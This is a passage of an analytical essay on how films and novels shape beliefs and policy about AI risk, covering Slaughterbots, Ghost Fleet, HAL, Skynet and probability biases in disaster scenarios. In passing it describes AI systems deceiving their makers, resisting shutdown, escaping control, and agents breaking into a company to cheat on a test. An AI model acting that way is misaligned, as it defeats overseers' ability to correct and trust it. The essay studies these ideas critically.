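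Reed's anecdote still illustrates how such stories spread. An aide promoting a new policy mentions that the president saw a Tom Cruise film, and reporters include it because it is more entertaining than a list of cabinet meetings. Readers may then remember the film rather than the meetings.

### *Slaughterbots* and the campaigners

Some film-makers set out to influence a particular negotiation. The Future of Life Institute, which later made *Artificial Escalation*, released the short film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in November 2017. In it, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then send swarms of the drones after politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film that month in Geneva, where governments were meeting at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons.

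Governments had agreed to hold those talks the year before, so the film can't be the reason they met. Years of further talks followed without a ban. The film may still have brought the campaign new supporters or made diplomats take small drones more seriously, but that isn't evidence that it changed what governments did.

Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, was one of the film's critics. He accepted that the components were real but thought the story needed too many things to go wrong at once. Governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons for killing civilians, terrorists would have to get hold of them in huge numbers, and nobody could have found an effective defence. Russell and his colleagues published a reply defending the film. The two sides disagreed about how likely the danger was, which a short film could hardly settle.

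Charli Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied the campaign against these weapons before *Slaughterbots* came out. Scholars often claimed that popular culture affected global policy but rarely looked at policy being made, so she interviewed leading campaigners and attended important campaign events. She was interested in a broader influence than the kind people claim for *WarGames*. A film that never causes a particular decision might still affect which dangers people can imagine and which proposals sound sensible to them.

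Campaigners made some use of fiction. Carpenter cites two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. One was titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and in the other she warned that science fiction might become reality. Carpenter also cites the 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes it easy for opponents to dismiss the subject as a film plot. Young and Carpenter later found that the phrase made no difference to public opposition, which suggests that campaigners gained less from it than their critics supposed.

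There is good evidence that science fiction entered the campaign's language, but only weak evidence that it changed any government's position. Interviews and observation are good ways to learn why campaigners choose their words, but they can't establish what a diplomat would have done if the campaign had used different ones.

### Novels for officers

Armed forces have also started asking for useful fiction, which is fiction written or commissioned to help them and officials think about future conflict. August Cole and P. W. Singer, two American defence writers, coined the term FICINT, or fictional intelligence, for much the same thing. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) is about a war between the United States and China, and *Burn-In* (2020) is about an FBI agent who works with a robot. Both have endnotes that refer to real technology.

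Cole and Singer later founded a company, also called Useful Fiction, that helps clients use stories to change their organisations. The US Marine Corps published its own collection of science fiction about future wars in 2016. Britain's Ministry of Defence published stories by Cole and Singer in 2023.

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, a review for the US Air Force's Air University, Colonel Mark Jacobsen writes that *Ghost Fleet* had an unusually large effect on the American defence world. Many commanders told their subordinates to read it, and its authors became popular speakers at defence events. Jacobsen thinks its greatest contribution may have been to spread the idea that war with China was possible and needed preparation.

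But the US government was already shifting its attention towards Asia, as President Barack Obama had announced in 2011, and Jacobsen writes that *Ghost Fleet* complemented an existing push to carry out that shift. Commanders who already wanted to prepare for war with China had an obvious reason to recommend a thriller about one. There is good evidence that officers read the novel, but it doesn't show that any of them made a different decision because of it.

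Jacobsen compares *Ghost Fleet* with two later novels. *2034* is by Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had praised *Ghost Fleet*. *White Sun War* is by Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general. Jacobsen mainly warns that each novel contains a theory of war that readers may absorb without noticing.

| Novel | How the war starts | How the fighting ends | The theory of war behind it |
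|---|---|---|---|
| *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | China attacks the US Pacific fleet and occupies Hawaii | An American electromagnetic gun decides a battle | Courage and better technology win battles, and winning battles wins the war |
| *2034* (2021) | Cyberattacks set off a crisis in which leaders keep misjudging each other | Another powerful country intervenes | Pride and miscalculation can carry a war beyond anyone's control |
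| *White Sun War* (2023) | China invades Taiwan | The United States uses technology it had held in reserve | Soldiers on the ground decide who wins |

Some of these theories may be right, and Ryan openly lists the lessons he wants readers to learn. But a novelist can make any theory succeed. The gun in *Ghost Fleet* works because Cole and Singer wanted it to, and an officer who enjoyed the book may trust such weapons more than any test would justify. Jacobsen points out that Americans have repeatedly expected better technology to bring quick victories and been disappointed.

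He also complains of "cyber magic" and "autonomy magic", where hackers and robots in these novels do things far beyond what real ones will manage in the near future, usually when the plot needs them to. This is worse for a reader trying to learn about AI than an obviously impossible machine. Few officers would base a plan on the Terminator, but others might base one on the autonomous aircraft in *White Sun War*, which Ryan sets in 2028.

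All three novels have trouble ending their wars. *Ghost Fleet* almost ignores the risk that China will use nuclear weapons, and *White Sun War* avoids the issue in its last chapters. *2034* takes the risk seriously but relies on an unlikely outside rescue to end the war. Jacobsen attributes this difficulty to the subject rather than to a lack of imagination. He thinks a war between the United States and China would be so disastrous that there may be no believable way to end it, and that this may be the novels' most important lesson.

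None of this evidence measures the stories' effect. Jacobsen's signs of influence are readers, praise and invitations to speak, all of which the novels could have earned by entertaining officers without changing any plans. Armed forces could test for an effect in the war games they already run. They could give half the players a story about a faulty AI adviser and the other half a briefing with the same facts, then see which group questions the adviser's recommendations more often. To learn whether any effect lasts, they would have to repeat the exercise months later with a different plot.

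### Do films do more than reports?

The best argument that they have is the story of Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military. Ware wrote a paper about the insecurity of networked computers about 15 years before *WarGames*. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware spent years warning the Defense Department, which ignored him. Then Lasker, who lived near RAND, asked Ware for help with the film's script. Ware told him that a hacker could get in because people left connections open to work from home at the weekend. Ware's warning eventually reached the Pentagon through President Reagan, who watched the film at Camp David.

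The comparison is close to fair, since the same expert gave much the same warning twice and only the film got a reaction. But by 1983 far more computers were in use, many of them connected to telephone lines, and teenagers were breaking into them, so a report might also have been better received that year. Reagan's question also led to studies and meetings, and the resulting directive needed people like Latham who already understood the problem. The film put the subject on the president's agenda, but reports had more influence after that.

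David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He found that scientists often advise film-makers to try to frighten the public into supporting their cause. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space that threaten the Earth, wanted to reduce what Kirby calls the "giggle factor", the tendency to find the idea funny. He says that people took the danger more seriously afterwards and that the films led to public hearings.

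However, asteroids were already getting serious attention before 1998. In 1992 a NASA report proposed a search for dangerous ones, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, which showed that such collisions happen and made headlines around the world. The films probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Kirby's advisers also had an interest in believing that their work had made a difference.

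The larger problem is selection bias in the examples. The Reagans held film nights at Camp David on Fridays and Saturdays from their first weekend there, which comes to several hundred films over eight years. People remember *WarGames* and *The Day After* because something happened afterwards, but they don't write about the films that a president enjoyed and then forgot. Even *The Terminator*, the best-known story of a machine uprising, is not credited with a directive.

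People who promote fiction as a tool of policy have a further reason to repeat the successes. On a podcast co-hosted by Singer, the co-author of *Ghost Fleet*, Parkes called *WarGames* the "grand daddy" of films that affect policy. He may well be right about *WarGames*, but nobody has counted the failures, and an army can't tell from one good example from 1983 how often a story it commissions will change anything.

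## What does a plot leave out or get wrong about AI risk?

A story about AI has to hold its audience, whether an army commissions it for its officers or a Hollywood studio produces it. It needs a villain, a hero and a place where they can meet. AI risk often has none of these, so writers usually change the danger to fit the plot.

### Why HAL kills

A villain needs a motive, so fictional AI tends to be malicious. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She says people tend to imagine a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

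Many of the failures researchers fear need no malice. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of asking for the quickest possible ride to the airport. Nobody has to tell a human driver not to steal a car or cut through a playground. A machine might do either, and nobody can list every unacceptable shortcut in advance. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for this gap between what people ask for and what they want.

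Rojas thinks HAL is a better warning than Skynet. HAL has to give the astronauts accurate information but also has orders to hide the mission's purpose from them. In an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, mission control blames a conflict between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gave a slightly different explanation, that HAL's designers had ranked the mission above the lives of the crew, but neither explanation requires HAL to hate anyone.

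However, the finished film leaves viewers to work out the conflict from a few hints. They hear a calm voice refuse to let a man back into his ship, and cannot easily tell whether the machine kills out of hatred.

Skynet is less of a villain than its reputation suggests. Its soldiers in *Terminator 2* have metal skulls and red eyes, but its motive for launching the missiles is plausible, because its operators are trying to switch it off. This is close to a real concern called instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because they can't achieve much while switched off. *AI Fables*, a forum post about what fiction could teach, lists instrumental convergence among the ideas worth conveying.

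Javorsky's correction could also mislead people into concluding that a machine without malice can't scheme. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* deceives its makers without hating them. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Rojas, some agents gave up on tasks they apparently couldn't solve, while others reasoned for longer and tried increasingly risky methods. Explaining this behavior doesn't require assuming ill will, but "it's only a tool" doesn't describe it very well either.

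### A drone that hesitates

Viewers can easily discount the body a film gives an AI. One of the interviewed academics predicted that the future would look "more like Google than like The Terminator". It is harder for a writer to avoid giving the machine a human mind.

Peter Watts tried to avoid humanizing a machine in his short story "Malak" (2010), about an armed drone called Azrael that eventually turns on its commanders. Watts tells readers that Azrael feels no thrill in a chase and wouldn't recognize itself in a mirror. But Walton points out in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that Watts still uses words such as "hesitated" and "uncertain". Even "remorseless" suggests a creature that could have felt remorse. Correcting every such word would have taken up most of the story. Catherynne Valente found a neater solution in *Silently and Very Fast* (2011), where she prints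 the words for the AI's feelings with a line through them.

Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) misrepresents why AI decisions are hard to understand. A scientist in the novel wants to open up Klara, an artificial companion, to find out how she reaches her decisions. Researchers want to do the same with real systems, whose decisions come from huge numbers of calculations that nobody can easily translate into reasons. But Klara narrates the novel and explains herself on almost every page, and, as Walton says, she is hard to understand only in the way that people are.

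HAL and Samantha were good predictions of how AI would sound, since today's chatbots do talk like people. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human terms had little immediate effect on readers' views. Fiction is more likely to mislead people about what, if anything, an AI feels when it speaks, because an audience that hears an apology will naturally assume regret.

Another academic proposed testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The test exposes a lot of nonsense, but it worked better in 2020, when the interviews took place. For example, "The software spent days trying to cheat on its exam" sounds ridiculous but is a fair summary of what happened in July 2026.

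### Missing Sarah Connor

In *The Terminator*, the robot kills 17 police officers in one station, according to the sequel, but it never manages to shoot Sarah, who has to survive because she is the heroine. Vinge's malevolent intelligence in *A Fire Upon the Deep* makes a similar mistake when it destroys the wrong ship. Walton notes that other writers let desperate people outwit an AI, much as people in older tales outwit the devil. In Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), the hero uploads endless pictures of petty crime to trick the authorities into sending more police to his area.

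These endings suggest that people can wait until a machine is stronger than they are and then beat it with courage or a clever trick. Someone who believed that would see little reason to act early. A contest against a machine that really planned better than its opponents might be too short and one-sided to make a good film.

But stronger machines do sometimes lose. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against one of the best programs in the world. He used a weakness that a good human player would have spotted but the program didn't. Film heroes may therefore have a better chance than pessimists allow, though another program had found the weakness for Pelrine after playing a huge number of games, and Sarah has no such help.

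Writers can also let the machine win, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, but such stories then have hardly any characters readers want to follow.

### One laboratory to blow up

A plot needs a setting, and in *Terminator 2* one man and one building stand in for a whole industry. The heroes learn that Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, is developing the technology that will become Skynet. When they tell him, he is horrified and helps them blow up his laboratory. Dyson gets more attention than most fictional AI developers, but no rival company is working on the same idea, and no regulator has ever asked about it. In the next sequel, the explosion turns out to have only delayed the war.

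For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. The academics worked in fields from computing to literature, and were asked which stories about AI were common and which were missing. They mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. Several complained that designers, programmers and operators rarely appear on screen, which turns the plot into people against machines and makes it hard to see who is responsible.

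The interviewees thought common stories were too extreme, with AI either solving everything or destroying everyone. They wanted more stories about bias and injustice, and about ordinary uses of AI in hospitals, farms, factories and mail sorting. One admitted, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories." Chubb and colleagues suggest that such stories are missing partly because sensational ones attract more attention and advertising money.

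The researchers acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about stories, not the stories themselves, and that the experts were insiders. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy*, looked at the same gap between killer robots and realistic technology, and examined almost 100 recent works of fiction. Almost all the academics Chubb interviewed who discussed superintelligence thought it belonged in fiction, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". Some of the realistic stories they wanted in 2020 would look complacent now.

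Some harms have no human equivalent, so a writer can't turn them into a character. Walton lists growing inequality, AI's energy use, the loss of skills and unfair automated decisions. HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018) describes American software that predicts crime from old police records, so it sends officers back to groups they already suspected, mostly Black Americans. This harm involves no robot and doesn't happen at a single moment. Showing it as an uprising would hide who suffers from it, because in an uprising everyone is a target.

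Slow harm from software can still make good drama. In January 2024 the British channel ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, about faulty accounting software that made the people running local post offices look like thieves. Courts had convicted more than 900 of them over about 16 years. The software wasn't AI, but the harm was gradual and spread across the country, and the series showed the managers and lawyers who let it continue. The writer made the story watchable by following one stubborn man and the people he brought together. But she could draw on a real scandal with real victims, which a writer warning about a future harm can't do.

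### "Neither can anyone else"

Better research can't overcome every limit, as Vernor Vinge discovered early in his career. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a link to a computer boosts a chimpanzee's intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to have the same treatment. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes Vinge's recollection of trying something similar and sending it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

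Arbital, a reference site with many pages on AI, states as a law that a character can't be much smarter than the author. The author would have to be as clever as the character to know what it would do next. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well by making those moves. But people can predict that a better player will win without knowing how, so an author can describe a superintelligence's victory more reliably than its plan.

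Vinge took Campbell's reply as advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise, and he later added that they could be senile. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he mentions two more devices. A disaster can send civilisation back to simpler technology, or, as in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of nature can restrict advanced minds to certain parts of the galaxy. He says that readers can often spot the device an author uses to keep room for "human-size characters".

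Authors can also cheat a little. Arbital lists three tricks that Yudkowsky identified:

- The author can plant something useful in an early chapter, which the character then appears to think of on the spot.
- The author can set only those puzzles that the character is able to solve.
- The author can decide that a plan which sounds good will work.

The last trick matters most for AI risk. Sable's plan succeeds because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that it did, but a plan that sounds brilliant might fail quickly in reality. A fictional superintelligence may therefore be both less clever and luckier than a real one, and readers can't tell which error is larger.

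The science fiction writer Larry Niven noticed that speed is easier to fake than intelligence, because a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This may be one reason so many fictional machines are simply fast. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, calls a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and writes that many speculations about superintelligence seem to be based on it. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years. If it wouldn't, even an accurate story about a machine that thinks 10 million times faster than a person would miss the more important difference, which is in intelligence.

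Campbell's "neither can anyone else" was a slight exaggeration. In 1959, Daniel Keyes had published "Flowers for Algernon", in which surgeons turn a man with a low IQ into a genius. Keyes shows the change through the man's spelling and vocabulary, summarises his discoveries, and soon takes the new intelligence away. The law also assumes that authors work alone, but a novelist today can get a superhuman chess move from a free program without knowing why it is good.

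### How long a machine takes to learn

In Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow Is Waiting" (2011), a bored student builds an artificial Kermit the Frog for a class assignment and accidentally creates a sentient being. Walton observes that many recent stories have a clear "before" and "after" like this, often separated by a technical breakthrough. A sudden awakening makes a good opening, but it leaves out the years in which machines are partly capable and people have to decide how far to trust them.

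In May 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that as far as he knew no novelist had realised that superintelligence would almost certainly follow a period in which millions of people could talk to barely intelligent machines for almost nothing. Murray Leinster came close in "A Logic Named Joe" (1946). Ordinary families in the story already use machines called logics to look things up, until a manufacturing fault makes one of them, Joe, helpful enough to tell anyone how to commit a perfect murder. Joe is dangerous because people misuse his answers, even though he has no malice and cannot move.

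Vinge's reply to the charge that awakenings are unrealistic is that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers. He imagined one protesting that "we were just tweaking some parameters". Gradual progress can still lead to a sudden discovery, because an ability may build up over several generations of AI without its makers noticing until somebody runs the right test.

Stories are less defensible when they show a machine teaching itself about the world in moments. Walton explains that machine learning starts with people choosing the data and a way of scoring the results. A program then runs the data through the model, scores the output, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers and repeats this a vast number of times. Walton says this takes anything from minutes to weeks, and for the largest language models it has taken months. The staff can do other things while they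 wait, which is partly why people say that a model "taught itself". The term "unsupervised learning" is also misleading, because it only means that nobody has labelled the examples by hand.

The cliché has some truth. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess and had it play against itself. Within about four hours it was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. This closely resembles the scene in *WarGames* where the computer learns from noughts and crosses. But DeepMind's researchers had designed the training and supplied thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero could also learn from the clear result of each chess game, whereas nobody can fight millions of nuclear wars to gather similar evidence.

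Films also tend to misrepresent how long each stage of AI development takes. A company can spend months training a large model and then run thousands of copies of it within a day. The months of training give people time to test the model or stop training it. A film that shows one machine learning everything overnight leaves out both this opportunity and the copies that follow.

Some errors are hard to notice because the audience already believes them. The AI in Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four v. ORWELL" (2023) keeps a perfect copy of everything it has read. Real language models generally don't, and developers treat word-for-word recall of training data as a fault. Walton points out that this kind of invention can't make readers see the world in a new way, because many of them will mistake it for fact.

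Walton analyses selected short stories, mostly from the decade before 2024, and doesn't count how often each error occurs. Walton also concedes that many of the writers weren't trying to explain machine learning.

### When Skynet stands for something else

Isabella Hermann, a German political scientist who studies science fiction, thinks many complaints about accuracy miss the point. In HIIG's *Terminator won't save us*, she argues that films about robots are "about us". They use machines to explore old desires and fears, or to show how people treat outsiders, which often requires the AI to be all-powerful or magical. She thinks it is a mistake to look to such films for advice about technology.

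In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) reads Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* as metaphors for oppressive systems that nobody can oppose. Her best example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which people run the world government in the novel but an AI called Indra runs it in the 2020 television series. She suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is accused of, would also replace the court with an AI.

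This reading partly answers the complaint that companies and regulators are missing, since the machine in the film may stand for them. *R.U.R.*, for example, makes much more sense as a play about workers than as a forecast about robots. But the metaphor obscures how people can deal with institutions. They can reform a court or sue a company, while characters facing Skynet usually try to destroy it.

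Heffernan (2023) goes further in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that literal readings of fiction do damage and tracing the idea of AI as an existential risk to fictional origins. But where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Film-makers don't always intend only a metaphor, either. Cameron has said that he warned people in 1984, which suggests he didn't see *The Terminator* as only about human oppression. Audiences can also read the film both literally and as metaphor, and many people know of it. In a 2019 survey that Hermann cites in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, 76% of German respondents knew the Terminator by name.

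### Writing something better

The Future of Life Institute has tried to replace stories like The Terminator with more hopeful ones. Scientific American describes a competition in which teams invented worlds with friendly AI, including one where an AI distributes goods fairly. The institute also helped set up a contest for television scripts. The first winning script was set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, but its plot still depended on a murder that shakes the residents.

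These stories change how people feel about AI more than what they understand about it. An AI that distributes everything fairly is as magical as one that destroys everything, unless the writer explains who controls it and how anyone could correct it.

*AI Fables* proposes short tales that each convey one idea. Stories about genies, for instance, show how a machine might do exactly what people ask and still not do what they want. One commenter who had written such stories now considers them misleading because they assume that people can give a superintelligence a wish at all. The commenter argues that nobody can make a superintelligence want a particular thing with present methods. Another replied that future methods might allow this, so the wording of the wish could still matter.

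Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, took a more ambitious approach in his thriller *Red Heart* by building current safety research, including some of his own, into the plot. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, written under the name raelifin, he complains that almost no fiction starts from the AI that now exists, and that at best the machine behaves like a "weird human". This is a little unfair to other writers. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020), for example, mentions hidden sources of data and machines that find shortcuts instead of doing the task.

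Harms takes the risk of misleading readers seriously. He once told a stranger that Disney didn't own Disney World, a claim he had picked up from a science fiction novel. He advises writers to point out where they are unsure and to let readers think about a question before the plot answers it. He doesn't always follow this advice, and repeats without comment the doubtful report that Biden grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*.

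Harms's knowledge should help him avoid mistakes about motives and training, but he still faces Vinge's limit, and a thriller still has to give its human characters something useful to do. An author's description of his own novel isn't evidence that it is accurate or that readers learn from it. Harms himself says *Red Heart* is "probably not" the story that will make the world take AI seriously.

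## Does one vivid story mislead people about how likely the danger is?

Even a novel that got every technical detail right would show only one way events could go. If a machine had a 30% chance of escaping, the novelist would still have to choose whether it escapes. Readers come away with some sense of how likely the danger is anyway, and a single story can push that sense too high or too low.

### Five steps and ten routes

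Suppose a story about an AI disaster has five steps: a company builds a very capable AI, the AI deceives its makers, it escapes, it finds money and helpers, and nobody stops it in time. If each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, every step seems likely, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A more detailed version with ten such steps would have a probability of about 11%.

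The danger can be substantial even if each story of disaster is improbable, because disaster could happen in many ways. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance of at least one happening would be about 40%, so a critic who correctly judged each route unlikely would still be wrong to feel safe.

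The 40% figure is based on the assumption that the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one had led to disaster would tell you nothing about the others. Real routes to an AI disaster probably share causes. If companies rush, many things are more likely to go wrong, and if researchers find a reliable way to control AI, that would block most routes at once. In every row of the table, each route has an overall 5% chance of leading to disaster.

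| How the ten routes relate to one another | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| Either all of them happen or none does | 5% |
| Developers have a 1 in 5 chance of being careless, which makes each route 25% likely; otherwise none can happen | 19% |
| Developers have a 1 in 2 chance of being careless, which makes each route 10% likely; otherwise none can happen | 33% |
| Independent | 40% |
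| No two of them can both happen | 50% |

Ten routes can therefore be barely more dangerous than one, or ten times as dangerous. These figures are invented, and the total risk depends heavily on them. If each route carried a 0.5% risk, ten independent routes would carry a total risk of only about 5%. Routes are also hard to count, because a storyteller can turn one route into ten by changing the weapon.

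### A cause makes a better story

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often get the first of these sums wrong. They judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, a mistake Tversky and Kahneman called the "conjunction fallacy". In July 1982 they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

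The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second figure should be lower, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. But the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which seems to have made it more believable. Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. He suggests that readers count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

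The same could happen with AI. "AI wipes out humanity" may sound absurd to someone who finds the story of Sable, with its overnight run and its cancer virus, quite believable. But Sable's story is only one of the ways AI could wipe out humanity.

Other psychologists have argued that part of the problem is the word "probable", which people can take to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out with a bet that didn't use the word. Students could win $25 by choosing a sequence of colours that then turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet. But 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose the longer one, which had more green and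 looked closer to the die's mix of colours.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading as the main way to judge how likely it was. They noted that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and against outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A story that follows an AI's takeover plan step by step can make the plan's success feel natural while leaving out the many small accidents that might ruin it.

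### Picturing an event

A story also gets its audience to picture events, which can change how likely they think those events are, even without an argument. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did students who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the result they imagined, but this made no difference.

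In Carroll's second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Imagining something can affect what people do as well as what they expect. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes research by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later offered it.

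Sherman and colleagues concluded that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. If the same is true of AI, stories are likely to distort people's sense of which dangers matter. A gradual loss of human influence over banks, courts and armies is harder to imagine than a robot with a gun, and someone who tries and fails to imagine it may take the failure as a sign that it won't happen.

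Repetition may add to the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine events in their own futures that involved people and places they knew, then rate each event's plausibility from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events scored 2.27 when students had imagined them once that day and 2.77 when they had imagined them four times. Ratings also rose for pleasant events but hardly changed for neutral ones. Unpleasant events started as the least plausible of the three kinds but were rated about as plausible as the others after four rounds.

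People who have watched dozens of uprising stories have had a lot of this kind of practice. However, the students imagined scenes from their own lives, and none of these experiments involved AI or a film. Brewer and colleagues' survey found that people who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger, so the effect seen in the laboratory may not carry over to people who have watched such films all their lives.

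### Films as precedents

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that people treat a film as a precedent, as if AI had already led to nuclear war on another planet and the only question were whether the same would happen here. He doesn't accuse them of believing the films, since nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story.

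Yudkowsky admits that he once argued from fiction himself. In a discussion about brain implants, someone argued that Vernor Vinge didn't expect them to make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using facts about a fictional character to settle a question about technology. The novel is some evidence of what Vinge expected, but Vinge may have had other reasons for writing the character that way.

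Yudkowsky also thinks that starting from a film skips most of the work of forecasting. He calls the idea that machines will keep people in pods a "100-bit proposition". The number is only an illustration, but each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so a 100-bit proposition is like one item on a list of about 10³⁰. Evidence worth 98 bits would narrow the list to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one item with almost no evidence. He objects even when people mention a film in order to reject it, because they still spend the conversation on robot armies and who would beat them.

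Yudkowsky offers no experiment measuring how much a film harms people's judgement. He has also told stories about AI, including Sable's. If his essay is right, many readers will remember Sable's story as something that happened.

### Dangers that make dull stories

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the dangers that make good stories. He called this "good-story bias". He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and without being replaced by another civilisation. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

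Bostrom's remedy is to give more credence to dull possibilities and less to exciting ones. He thinks this might also raise the estimated probability of existential risks as a group. That makes sense if the heroes win in most of the exciting possibilities, because the correction would then shift probability from narrow victories to sudden extinction.

He introduced this argument with the word "suppose" and described research on how people perceive risk as "rather messy". The bias is plausible, but he didn't measure it, so readers can't tell from his argument how much to adjust an estimate. They could also easily adjust too far, because most dull possibilities never happen either, and a danger isn't more likely just because nobody has made a film about it.

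A similar bias may affect experts. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that research on existential risk has often focused on dangers with a single origin and a clear path to extinction. Catastrophe could instead come from several interacting social and natural processes, each of which seems too minor to deserve attention. Films may not be the reason for this focus, since a danger with one clear cause is also easier to study.

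### Finding the way out

Critch's experience suggests that a single story can also make people feel too safe. People often asked him for one story of how things could go wrong. When he told a plausible one, they thought of a way humanity could avoid it and went back to believing there was no risk, so he had to tell another.

If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of happening, closing one lowers the total chance of disaster only from 40% to 37%, but Critch's listeners behaved as if it had fallen to zero.

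People who find a hole in one story and then doubt the wider danger may have better reasons than it seems. Listeners generally expect a speaker to begin with the strongest example, so a hole in it gives them some grounds for doubting the rest. An answer to one story may also answer others. For example, if every route to disaster needed the internet, "Don't connect it to the internet" would block them all.

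Some people reject a warning because it sounds like science fiction. H. G. Wells complained about this in his 1897 essay "The Extinction of Man". If a story-writer put the real possibility of human extinction into a tale, he wrote, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". But a resemblance to fiction is poor evidence against a danger, because writers have imagined so many things that some real events are bound to resemble a plot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company to cheat on a test, which might have seemed a far-fetched plot for a film that spring.

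The objection is fair when someone offers only a story. A person who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has no evidence for that fear, but their lack of evidence doesn't show that AI is safe.

### Writing yourself into the disaster

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of making a distant danger feel real by having people help write a story about themselves. People first answer questions about their lives. A set of language models then works out how an event might affect someone like them and writes an opening. Participants continue the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

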